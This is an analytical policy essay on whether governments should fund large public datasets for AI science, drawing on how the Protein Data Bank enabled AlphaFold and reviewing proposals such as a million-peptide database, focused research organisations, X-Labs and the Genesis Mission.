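# Should governments fund large public datasets for AI science?

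## What did the Protein Data Bank contribute to AlphaFold?

Machine-learning programs for science learn from measurements, which somebody has to pay for. Whether governments should pay, and for which measurements, became an active question in research policy after 2020, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold began to predict the shapes of most proteins nearly as accurately as laboratories measure them. AlphaFold learned largely from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive of experimentally determined structures that structural scientists set up in 1971. Writers at the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists and other policy organisations conclude that governments should build a "PDB for X", a public dataset that would do for another field what the PDB did for protein structure prediction. Others hold that progress in AI science depends mainly on better models,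 more computing power, faster experiments or data that companies keep private. The case for public funding relies heavily on one example, AlphaFold, so it matters how much the PDB contributed to its success.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, is easy to read because it follows from the DNA. Finding the shape is slow because a laboratory typically has to purify the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystal and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that determining one structure takes months to years, and that about 100,000 unique proteins had known structures, compared with billions of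 known sequences. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown decades earlier that the sequence determines the fold, which gave people reason to hope that a computer could predict the shape from the sequence, a problem known as protein structure prediction.

### AlphaFold's ingredients

The PDB supplied the correct answers for AlphaFold's training. Jumper and colleagues gave a neural network the sequence of a protein whose structure a laboratory had already solved, and the network predicted the positions of its atoms. They then measured how far the prediction was from the deposited structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error, repeating this over about ten million samples. They used structures released up to the end of April 2018. Because the archive contains many near-duplicates, they sampled less often from large clusters of similar chains so that the proteins with the most entries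 would not dominate the training.

Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold uses related sequences from other organisms, which it finds in databases and lines up in rows so that corresponding amino acids fall in the same column. These alignments give clues to the protein's shape through coevolution. If two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may spoil the fit unless the other shrinks. Their columns therefore tend to change together over evolutionary time, which hints at which parts of the protein touch. According to *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023), biologists had tried versions of this idea for more than two decades, but had too few sequences to make it work well until cheap DNA sequencing filled the databases. Genome projects and environmental surveys had collected those sequences for their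 own purposes. The sequences were cheap to obtain, but processing them took a lot of computation. The alignments in OpenProteinSet, a public reconstruction of AlphaFold's training data, took more than four million hours to compute.

Jumper and colleagues tested how much the sequence data mattered by removing some of it and predicting the same proteins again. Removing either of two large collections, BFD or MGnify, lowered accuracy by less than one point of GDT, a score out of 100 for how much of a predicted backbone lies close to its true position. Removing both lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on average, with most proteins' scores hardly changing and a few falling by more than 20 points. This fits their finding that accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100.

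The network's design also mattered. One part passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table of every pair of amino acids in the protein. The table has to describe an object that can exist in space, so if amino acid A is near B, and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. The designers built this triangle rule into the way the network updates the table. A second part turns the table into coordinates. Jumper and colleagues credit such built-in geometry with letting the network learn far more efficiently from the PDB's limited data. When they removed components one at a time, they found that several mechanisms contributed to the network's accuracy.

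The AlphaFold team also used the archive to generate more training examples. A first version of the network, trained on the PDB, predicted structures for 355,993 sequences that had no experimentally determined structure. The team kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture in which three-quarters of the examples were these predictions and the rest came from the PDB. This improved accuracy considerably. The final network therefore had more examples to learn from than the number of experimental structures suggests, though the added examples still depended on the PDB.

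Computing power was a minor ingredient by the standards of large AI systems. A training run took 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips about eleven days. (The figure leaves out the designs that the team tried and dropped.)

Finally, the field had long had a fair test, which let everyone in it see at once how much AlphaFold had improved on earlier methods. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers or tune its program to them. Independent assessors score the results. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts that accuracy rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, while methods still failed on hard proteins, then jumped in 2018 and again in 2020. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom,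 compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

### How many structures did it need?

The obvious way to test how much the Protein Data Bank contributed is to retrain AlphaFold on fewer structures. DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold but not for training it, so outsiders could not try this until Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the system and trained it from scratch. Their copy matched the original on a set of recent proteins, with an lDDT score of 0.911 against 0.913. lDDT runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distances between neighbouring atoms agree with those in the real structure.

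They then retrained the copy on random samples of the roughly 132,000 protein chains in the full training set. With all the data the network peaked at 0.83 in the early phase of training. With 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the total, it passed 0.81. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, and Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the first AlphaFold, the best program of 2018, had managed a median of 0.62 at CASP. (The two scores come from different sets of proteins, and the CASP set was probably the harder, so the comparison is loose.)

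The other nine-tenths of the PDB may still have mattered. These were short training runs, and at that stage even the network trained on all the data scored well below the finished system's 0.911. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that briefly trained networks miss the rarer structural elements and the finer physics. We don't know how accurate a network would become if it were fully trained on 10,000 chains. The networks trained on small samples also still had their alignments, so they got hints from the sequence databases about which parts of a protein touch. And they used a design that DeepMind had developed with the whole archive available for testing ideas, an advantage that a field with 10,000 examples and no AlphaFold to copy would lack.

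The variety of proteins in the training data seems to have mattered more than their number. Ahdritz and colleagues sorted proteins by the overall arrangement of their folds, removed whole groups from training, and tested the network on groups it had never seen. A network trained on a tenth of the fold types, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains drawn at random, though the two were tested on different proteins. Still, removing fold types hurt performance less than one might expect. Networks trained almost entirely on helices or almost entirely on sheets (the two common building blocks of proteins) scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both.

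The design doesn't make up for every gap. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes an experiment in which Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold's network with alternative shapes held out of the training data. The retrained network recovered 57% of the alternatives, mostly those that differed modestly from the shape it was trained on, but it systematically failed on proteins that switch folds.

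My reading of these experiments would be wrong if it set the archive against the algorithm.

 A better design got by on fewer structures, but it took a large and varied archive to find that design and to prove it.

### The archive and the research that filled it

The PDB is an archive that collects, checks and shares results that others paid to produce. Funding it is therefore different from funding a data-generation project, which pays for new measurements to build a dataset. The phrase "PDB for X" obscures this difference.

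The PDB took decades to become the archive that DeepMind used. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a 2025 history by Berman and Burley, two of the archive's leaders, describes how deposition began as voluntary. By the 1980s it was clear that valuable data would be lost without firmer rules, and the crystallographer Fred Richards helped organise a petition to make deposition a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and in time most journals refused to publish a structure without a PDB entry number. The archive had passed 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and 230,000 by early 2025. Its staff check each entry's chemistry and geometry, compare its sequence with the sequence databases and put everything into one machine-readable format. Since 2008 crystallographers have also had to deposit the underlying experimental data, so that staff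 can check the atomic positions against it.

All this costs little. The American partner in the archive, RCSB PDB, spent about $420 in 2023 to check and process each new structure, and about $10 to keep each existing one. Berman and Burley put the total cost of preservation at about 1% of the cost of determining the structures. Research funders paid to determine the structures, mostly in small amounts, because they wanted to know how particular proteins worked.

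Most estimates of what that research cost work out to about $100,000 per structure, and the totals rise because the archive grows. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, gives a replacement cost of nearly $14 billion for 137,000 structures. Berman and Burley give $21 billion for 214,070 structures and nearly $23 billion for 227,000. The $15 billion that often appears in policy writing is consistent with the same cost per structure and an archive of about 150,000 structures, a size the PDB reached around 2019. In *Black-box data*, Naef and Bronstein (2026) give a much higher figure of "up to $50 billion", which would require more than twice the usual cost per structure. They take it from a Rutgers University news article, *Protein Data Bank Marks 50 Years*, and show no calculation. Both men also work with Proxima, a biotechnology company that generates biological data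 for AI, and a very expensive PDB suits their argument that biology needs cheaper kinds of data.

These sums cover every entry, including many repeats, so none of them is what a government would have had to spend to get AlphaFold. Burley, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*, count more than 1,450 crystal structures of a single coronavirus protein, the target of the drug Paxlovid. At $100,000 each, the 10,000 chains in the OpenFold experiment would cost about $1 billion. This rough figure is probably too low for the reasons given above, but it suggests that a planned collection could cost much less than replacing the whole archive.

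### The Protein Structure Initiative

Structural biology has tried a planned collection. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences ran the Protein Structure Initiative from 2000 to 2015 and spent $764 million on it. Ordinary laboratories pick proteins they want to understand, but the Initiative's large centres picked many because the Protein Data Bank held nothing similar, and solved their structures on something like a production line. The stated aim was to make the structures of most proteins obtainable from their DNA sequences, by solving one member of each protein family and having computers model its relatives.

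The Initiative produced about 7,000 structures at roughly $109,000 each. This is no cheaper than the usual estimate, but the money also paid for robots and methods that other laboratories adopted, and Berman and Burley credit the programme with major gains in efficiency. Its structures stood out for their novelty. *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (Chandonia and Brenner, 2006) found that in the year to January 2005, centres like the Initiative's, in the United States and elsewhere, solved about half of the structures that were the first for their protein family. It also found that papers from traditional laboratories were cited more, and that the best of those laboratories were about as efficient as the centres.

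Many biologists thought the programme wasted money. Gregory Petsko, a structural biologist, called for an end to it in a 2007 column, *An idea whose time has gone*. He argued that structures of proteins nobody was studying taught biologists little, and that the money would do more good as grants to individual investigators. A review panel that reported the same year acknowledged the technical progress but doubted that the large centres benefited biomedical research enough to justify their cost. Defenders replied that the critics were using the wrong measure. In *Structural genomics is the largest contributor of novel structural leverage*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2009) judged the programme by its "leverage", the number of other proteins that a new structure allows computers to model. The institute shifted the programme's last phase towards proteins that biologists had requested, then let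 the programme end.

AlphaFold strengthens the defenders' side of this argument but does not settle it. If variety matters more than bulk, as the OpenFold experiments indicate, then 7,000 structures chosen for their novelty were more useful as training data than 7,000 typical ones. Petsko could be right that few people would ever look at them individually and still be wrong about their value. But they made up only about 5% of the archive when AlphaFold was trained, and testing their contribution directly would mean retraining the network without them. The episode shows how hard such programmes are to judge, since the panel reported seven years in and the largest use of the data came thirteen years later.

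### When the recipe works

Some of what helped AlphaFold was specific to proteins. Predicting the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence is an unusually well-defined problem, because most proteins have essentially one structure and a laboratory can determine it. The known structures were stored in a standard, machine-readable format, and the CASP benchmark showed whose methods were ahead. Naef and Bronstein stress the well-defined problem and the benchmark, and note that in other areas of biology, such as single-cell research, people sometimes cannot agree on what to predict from the data. The sequence databases also supplied a second, much larger body of evidence that the PDB's funders did not have to pay for.

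Coverage is the easiest condition to overlook, because the PDB happened to meet it. Naef and Bronstein suggest that nature reuses a limited number of folds and that the PDB already included most of them. They cite a large survey of known sequences in which AlphaFold predicted just one new fold, but admit this could also mean that AlphaFold is bad at predicting new folds.

The PDB's coverage is uneven for the complexes that matter to drug designers, who want to know how a small molecule sits in its protein. Ferreira de Freitas and Schapira (2017), in *A systematic analysis of atomic protein–ligand interactions in the PDB*, assembled 11,016 good examples from more than 500 protein families. According to Naef and Bronstein, over 45% of them come from ten families. Kinases, a favourite target of cancer drugs, supply 1,588, and together with two families of protein-cutting enzymes they make up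 about a quarter of the collection, because laboratories studied proteins already important to medicine. Prediction of these complexes lags well behind prediction of single proteins, and it depends strongly on whether the training data contained something similar. The PDB's deposition rules, checking and file format did not prevent these gaps, because the archive holds only what its depositors choose to study. Filling them means paying someone to measure proteins that few laboratories would choose themselves, as the Protein Structure Initiative did for folds.

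Public data has also supported AI in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces ERA5, a public hourly record of the global atmosphere since 1940, for the European Union's Copernicus programme. The Centre runs one modern weather model over the past and corrects it with observations made at the time by satellites, balloons and ground stations. This gives a value for every hour at every point on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Google DeepMind trained its forecasting system GraphCast on 39 years of this record. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that GraphCast beat the Centre's leading single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

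ERA5 meets most of the same conditions, and it meets the coverage condition by design. The question is clear, the format is uniform, and every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. It did not need a counterpart to the sequence databases. A single institution planned ERA5 and computed it to one standard, using decades of publicly funded observations, so it is closer to a data-generation project than the PDB, which archives other people's results. Climate scientists and forecasters also used it from the start, and their use would have justified the expense even if nobody had trained a neural network on it.

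## What do the proposals ask governments to pay for?

Most advocates of a PDB for X want one body to plan a dataset and pay for new measurements, which is closer to ERA5 than to the PDB itself. They argue that a large, standardised dataset would make a useful AI model possible, but that governments will have to pay for it. In their view, companies will either refuse to pay for data that competitors could copy, or pay and keep the data secret. University scientists will not produce it either, because their careers depend on publishing papers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published several proposals of this kind. Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (IFP, 2025) makes this argument in full.

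### The market-failure argument

It is hard to know in advance whether a dataset will lead to a useful model. AlphaFold shows that one can, but the PDB's founders were not planning to train a neural network, so their success is weak evidence that a committee can pick the right dataset beforehand. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*, Correa (2025) advised the White House on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists to start with problems that have a huge number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success, but conceded that nobody can identify every important dataset in advance.

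The reasoning behind the claim about companies is that a dataset is expensive to make and almost free to copy, so a company that publishes one bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. But a company can keep its data secret and profit from the models it trains on them, which gives it a reason to invest. Naef and Bronstein describe how Proxima, the company they work with, measured on a very large scale which parts of proteins lie close together and used the results in its own model, Neo-1. Where companies do this, the data exist, but no one else can use them and work is duplicated. A government might then do better to buy access than to repeat the measurements. The case for paying for new measurements is stronger in fields where no company expects a product soon.

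Academic scientists have poor incentives to build datasets. Tabarrok's earlier essay for IFP, *How Scientific Incentives Stalled the Fight Against Antibiotic Resistance* (2024), describes laboratories that test hundreds or thousands of peptides (short chains of amino acids), publish the one that works and leave the failures unpublished, even though a model needs them to learn what to avoid. But academics filled the Protein Data Bank (PDB) because journals required them to deposit their data as a condition of publication. Such a rule costs far less than a new laboratory, but it only yields data that scientists have already chosen to collect.

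Even if companies and universities both underinvest, a particular dataset may not be worth its price. It competes with other research for money, which was Petsko's complaint about the Protein Structure Initiative, and that competition has increased. Buntz (2026), in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*, reported that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a large programme for independent research teams while facing a proposed 55% cut to its core budget. Philanthropists already pay for some open datasets, so a government would need to show that its money adds to theirs.

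### The million-peptide database

Tabarrok's proposal concerns peptides that could treat antibiotic-resistant infections, which kill more than 1.2 million people a year. Some peptides kill bacteria by attaching to their negatively charged membranes and making holes in them, and bacteria evolve resistance to this less easily than to ordinary antibiotics. Tabarrok thinks the main obstacle is finding sequences that work against a given infection without poisoning the patient. Researchers already train small models to predict this from the sequence, but they have little data. The database APD3 is carefully curated but has just under 4,000 peptides, mostly from frogs and other amphibians. CAMPR4 has about 20,000, but around half are predicted or synthetic sequences that may never have been tested experimentally.

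The IFP plan has two phases, both under the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which also ran the Protein Structure Initiative. In the first, the institute would merge the existing databases into one format within a year, at a cost of perhaps $5 million. In the second, it would pay universities and national laboratories to make and test new peptides until the collection reached a million. Tabarrok expects this second phase to take less than five years and cost less than $350 million.

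The timetable assumes SPOT synthesis, which builds many peptides at once in spots on a sheet of cellulose. One researcher can make 400 in six days, and an automated pipetting machine raises that to between 6,000 and 8,000. Tabarrok allows only another week to test each batch, an estimate he gives for 400 peptides and then applies to 8,000. At 8,000 every two weeks, a million peptides would take just under five years, as the timetable assumes. At 6,000, they would take about 6.4 years. Several machines and teams working in parallel could make up the time, at extra cost.

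The budget assumes a method other than buying the peptides from commercial suppliers, who charge $5–10 per amino acid. At that price, a peptide of 20 amino acids costs $100–200 and a million cost $100–200 million. The $350 million ceiling would then leave $150–250 per peptide for testing it against several microbes and against human cells. SPOT synthesis can cost less than 1% of the commercial price, which would put the cost of making the peptides below $2 million and leave testing as nearly the whole expense. The ceiling may well be generous, but Tabarrok doesn't estimate what the tests cost, so there is no way to tell yet.

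Tabarrok is wrong about the main precedent, the Protein Structure Initiative. He credits it with hundreds of thousands of structures that became AlphaFold's essential training data, but it produced about 7,000, and even the whole PDB had only about 150,000 around 2019. In the earlier IFP essay, he correctly writes "thousands" but makes the same error two sentences later. The error makes planned data collection look far cheaper than it was. The Initiative cost $764 million, or about $109,000 per structure. If it had produced 200,000 structures, each would have cost less than $4,000. Most of AlphaFold's training data came from ordinary research grants, which Tabarrok considers unsuited to building datasets.

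The project would meet several of the conditions that helped AlphaFold. A single programme could impose one format and record failures as well as successes. The question is also fairly clear, though a peptide's effect depends on the microbe and the dose, so the answer is less clear-cut than a protein structure. Tabarrok does not propose a blind contest like CASP, but the organisers could add one cheaply by withholding some of the results.

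A bigger worry is that a million peptides may cover too little of the possible range. There are about 10²⁶ possible peptides of 20 amino acids, and nobody knows whether antimicrobial activity follows a small set of patterns, as protein folds seem to. The choice of peptides could therefore matter more than the number tested, and Tabarrok doesn't say which ones to test.

In a related experiment described by Naef and Bronstein, Thompson and colleagues made 100,000 random peptides, each 20 amino acids long, and used yeast to measure which ones clump together. A model trained on the results outperformed every existing predictor, all of which had been trained on smaller collections chosen by people. Clumping is a simpler property than killing bacteria while sparing human cells, but the result suggests that a model can learn a good deal from a random sample.

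Researchers at the University of Texas have already tested 800,000 peptides at once for antimicrobial activity. They gave each bacterium DNA instructions for a different peptide, which it made and carried on its membrane. They then used sequencing to find which bacteria had stopped multiplying. The method is cheap enough for one laboratory to use at this scale, but it provides only one crude measurement of each peptide. It also never isolates the peptide, which limits what else researchers can test. The larger budget would mainly pay for several kinds of measurement on each peptide, including whether it harms human cells.

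### Paying to plan before paying to collect

*Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects* (DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a way for the US government to choose which datasets to fund, without recommending a particular one. Scientists from several disciplines would first identify a target and set quality standards for the data, then develop the measuring method and find out what each data point costs. Automated facilities, such as national laboratories, would adopt the method and have to pass certification. Scientists in universities and companies could then request measurements at a subsidised price. The results would go into a permanent public database with safeguards for privacy and biosecurity.

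An agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would award $1–5 million for the first two steps and $10–50 million to collect the data. The government could then drop a weak idea before paying for data collection. A planning award would suit the peptide project well, since a few million dollars could be enough to find out what testing would cost. The largest collection award, $50 million, would allow $50 per peptide. That might be enough with SPOT synthesis and cheap tests, but certainly not at commercial prices.

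DeBenedictis and colleagues also want agencies to pay some research grants in instalments, releasing the money as recipients deposit data. The PDB's rule ties deposition to publication, so extending it to funding could also bring in results that nobody publishes. To protect patents and papers, they would let recipients embargo their data for one to two years. For example, a protein engineer who patents new protein sequences would lose out if the database released them immediately.

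If scientists can request measurements, they will probably ask for the proteins or microbes that already interest them, which is how the PDB's collection of drug complexes became lopsided. The planners would need to reserve part of the budget for gaps that nobody asks to fill, and DeBenedictis and colleagues do not say how they would do this. The Federation has since adopted their phased model. Correa adds that agencies should pair each dataset with a benchmark contest and give researchers extra money to clean up data they already hold.

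### Who would do the work?

Universities could do all this with ordinary grants, but the usual grant is a poor fit. In the United States the standard biomedical award, the R01, typically gives one laboratory head about $600,000 a year for three to five years to pursue a specified project. The peptide project's ceiling would equal more than a hundred R01s, at $3 million each for a full term. Splitting the work among a hundred laboratories would make it hard to keep measurements comparable. Reviewers favour novelty, which later batches of peptides would lack. University laboratories also lose staff regularly because they rely on students and postdoctoral researchers. Existing grants for research centres don't necessarily help. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* (Watney, 2025) argues that most such centres have worked as loose collaborations between separate laboratories.

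One alternative is the focused research organisation (FRO), a non-profit whose full-time team works towards a single engineering-style goal, such as a dataset or tool, and which has a planned end. *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* gives the target duration as three to seven years. Adam Marblestone, an early proponent, now directs Convergent Research, a Massachusetts organisation that sets up and supports FROs, largely with philanthropic money.

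Align, a non-profit that DeBenedictis founded, already runs a small version of the process described in the Federation memo. Its Open Datasets Initiative collects ideas from biologists and machine-learning researchers, develops the best into proposals and sends them to outside reviewers. According to Align's *The Datasets*, many datasets end when a student graduates or a company closes, so Align develops every protocol in at least two facilities to test whether the method depends on a particular scientist's skill. Researchers can send in samples and receive the results, which become public after an embargo. Philanthropic initiatives of Eric and Wendy Schmidt and of Ken Griffin support the work.

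Caleb Watney, IFP's co-founder, wants the government to fund such teams on a larger scale. The plan IFP published in August 2025 would create 25 independent institutions called X-Labs and give each $10–50 million a year for seven years, a total of $1.75–8.75 billion. One of the plan's four types of award is for FRO-like teams that remove a defined bottleneck, such as a missing dataset.

NSF has adopted the name and part of the idea. In May 2026 it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for its own X-Labs, a sum that Correa (2026) puts at roughly 2% of its research budget. Under NSF's rules, a team can receive up to $1.5 million to prepare for nine to twelve months, then up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with possible renewal. The team must control its own spending, hiring and intellectual property without a university's approval. The first two topics were scientific instruments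 and quantum systems, and in September NSF added three more, including one called "From Sequence to Function". Zhang (2025) reported in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* that the agency expected to select teams in the first half of 2026. In early December, however, NSF's programme page listed no awards and advertised an introductory webinar for January 2027.

The NSF programme would probably reject a plan for a PDB for X that ended with publishing a dataset, because NSF requires results that go beyond papers and scientific datasets. A team could still collect data as a step towards building an AI model for protein structure prediction, which NSF gives as an example of the technology it wants. Large awards to a few teams also concentrate risk that small grants spread out, and Watney told Zhang that funders using this model have a greater need to bet on the right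 team. The Protein Structure Initiative is a reason for caution, since the best traditional laboratories turned out to be about as efficient as its large centres.

### Other designs for the data

Seemay Chou, a structural biologist who directs funding at the Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, thinks many efforts to generate data by brute force will run into diminishing returns. In *From systems operators to systems architects* (2025), Chou argues that "the next PDB is the PDB", extended from still structures to moving ones. Proteins work by changing shape. Crystallographers work out a protein's average shape from bright spots in the scattered X-rays. The fainter haze between the spots contains information about the protein's other shapes, but crystallographers usually discard it because it is hard to interpret. Astera has put $5 million into the Diffuse Project, in which several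 universities and scientists from national laboratories are redesigning the process so that any crystallographer could capture and use the haze.

Crystallographers filled the PDB with standardised data as a by-product of their normal work, so each addition cost little extra. Chou's main point is that a second dataset could grow in the same way if crystallographers routinely kept the haze as well. Chou allows seven to ten years for the method to start spreading rapidly. The approach is cheap because other funders pay for the underlying experiments, but the new data would therefore share the PDB's bias towards popular proteins. Nobody yet knows whether the haze contains enough information to train a good model of protein motion.

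Naef and Bronstein recommend experiments designed for machines, which trade precision for volume. Scientists prefer small, clean datasets that they can interpret, but a neural network can often learn more from a large, varied and noisy one. For example, Rocklin's laboratory attached a DNA tag to each protein in a huge mixture, added enzymes that cut up loosely folded proteins, and sequenced the tags of the proteins that survived. This produced more than 776,000 measurements of protein stability. Researchers at Microsoft used them to help train BioEmu, which predicts the range of shapes a protein adopts, so this approach is also an alternative way to reach Chou's goal.

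Naef and Bronstein's evidence that networks tolerate noise includes Rolnick and colleagues' experiment, in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy even with 100 wrong labels for every right one, though it still needed a minimum number of correct labels. Laboratory errors can be harder to overcome than random mislabelling, because a faulty test may err in the same direction every time and the network will learn the fault. Naef and Bronstein accept that researchers need clean data to check the resulting models, so a public programme based on their proposal would have to pay for both noisy and clean data. Cheaper experiments also weaken the case for public money somewhat, since more companies can afford them.

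Ben Reinhardt, in IFP's *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), doubts that curated datasets of any kind will be enough, because scientists never write down much of what they know and use at the bench. A paper on making carbon nanotubes may give the temperature and the catalyst but leave out that the reactor needs three hours to settle, that residue from the last run affects the yield, or how a faulty run looks and sounds. Reinhardt points out that language models became broadly capable by training on the whole internet, and he wants an equivalent record of laboratory work. New laboratories would do serious research while recording everything from body-camera video to keystrokes and machine instructions, and would train models on the recordings to speed up their own work.

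Reinhardt puts the cost at $2 billion over eight years. Twenty pilot laboratories would share $200 million for two years, and the best five would then share $900 million over three years and another $900 million over the next three. The IFP essay gives each laboratory's later funding as $50 million a year in some places and $60 million in another, but only the higher figure adds up to $2 billion. Private partners could pay 25–50% of the cost in return for preferential access to the data, but that access would compromise the aim of creating a public resource.

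The comparison with language models is optimistic because five publicly funded laboratories would produce a far smaller record than the internet, which billions of people wrote for their own reasons. No experiment supports Reinhardt's forecast that research in the chosen fields could become 10 to 100 times more productive. He also doesn't specify what the models should predict, because he expects the laboratories to discover which recordings are useful as they go. The pilots, which account for only a tenth of the budget, would at least test whether scientists can work well under constant recording and whether the recordings help.

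## Who already pays for open scientific data?

Governments already spend a good deal on data for AI science, but most of the traceable money goes to cleaning and connecting measurements that scientists made years ago. Companies and foundations paid for several of the largest new datasets of the past two years and gave them away. Someone who accepts the market-failure argument would not expect companies to do this.

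### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, whose supercomputers, X-ray sources and particle accelerators produce data that few others could. Under President Biden, the department proposed Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), but according to IFP the initiative never got beyond planning. President Trump instead launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

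The order relies on data the government already holds. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, it treats data from agencies such as NASA and the National Institutes of Health as critical, and it gave the Department of Energy 120 days to plan how to use data from federal and other sources. It set no budget. Its centrepiece is a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and "unique datasets", according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

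The first awards came in December 2025 and totalled $320 million, mostly for the national laboratories. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that $40 million would go to building the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to other researchers, and $30 million to a consortium that develops AI models. Some of the competitions for these awards had opened in 2024, before Genesis existed. Part of the money came from the July 2025 budget law, which gave the department $150 million for scientific AI models, mainly for cleaning and preprocessing data.

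In July 2026 the Department of Energy picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The largest will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) describes the projects as "AI-enabled scientific workflows" and gives no figure for new measurements. In October the department announced six smaller awards and twelve bigger ones, which total $159 million and average about $13 million, and put the first year's total at 297 projects. One of the twelve resembles a PDB for X. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand the database of structures of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, five-fold for training AI models, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Other projects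 will presumably produce data as a by-product, but the share of Genesis money intended for new data looks small.

Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports much larger commitments of more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, but none of this is a budget for open datasets. Industry's share comes as computing power, access to AI models and similar contributions. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) attributes more than $1.5 billion of the federal share to the Defense Department, most of it planned for fiscal 2027.

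Companies that join the Genesis consortium contribute computing power, AI services or expertise in exchange for access to the department's data and facilities. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* points out that the order lacks public rules on data access, ownership and licensing, so it is less clear what everyone else may use. A platform could make old federal data far easier to find and still be less open than the PDB, which anyone can download.

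IFP wants the department to narrow its ambitions. Genesis began with 26 challenges, from fusion energy to digitising old nuclear records, and IFP notes that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares Genesis, had one goal. It advises the department to keep generating datasets, a clear strength because of its unusual instruments, and to think hard before paying for new AI models, because industry leads there. Genesis is still backing a model, Genesis-Science-1, which Argonne National Laboratory and the company Arcee AI are developing. They will train it on the working practices of the national laboratories, including old simulation code and failed runs. In *About Genesis-Science-1*, Argonne promises to release the model's weights, the numbers that let others run and adapt it. That meets one of IFP's own tests for a worthwhile public model, so the plan partly fits IFP's advice.

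### Is other research paying for it?

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for a new AI and quantum office at the department, and in November 2026 a Senate draft included at most about $467.8 million for work related to Genesis. IFP reports that most of the funding so far has come from the department's regular budget and that the 26 challenges draw largely on existing projects, so some of the apparently new spending was already under way.

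Scientists worry that the rest comes at their expense. When the department created separate offices for AI and fusion in late 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that its Office of Science, the largest American funder of the physical sciences, would shrink. The administration's 2027 request then proposed cutting that office by 13%, according to AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, has rejected reports that the office is diverting research funds to the programme. Gil had already argued in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Congress must appropriate more for science if the programme is to last.

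Gil may be right that nobody has taken money from a particular grant programme, but when a new priority draws on a flat or falling budget, other work gets less unless the priority only relabels existing work. It is hard to tell from the published sums how much of Genesis is relabelling, and the share probably differs between fields.

According to AIP, the 2027 request would close the department's Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility and end most of its management of earth and environmental data. The remaining related modelling work would focus on AI and Genesis. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI still requires a huge effort. That effort would be worth less if the department stopped collecting the observations and dismissed the people who look after them.

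### Britain's strategy

The UK government, by contrast, says in its *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) that it will prioritise generating new data over improving old data, because new measurements can fit a specific research problem and laboratory automation is making them faster to produce. It makes exceptions for records nobody could recreate, such as decades of data from fusion experiments. The strategy has a budget of up to £137 million, which must also cover computing, people and automated laboratories across five fields. It also requires the national research funder's own facilities to store and curate all useful experimental data by 2030. Structural biologists already routinely deposit data in the PDB, and this requirement would extend that practice well beyond their field.

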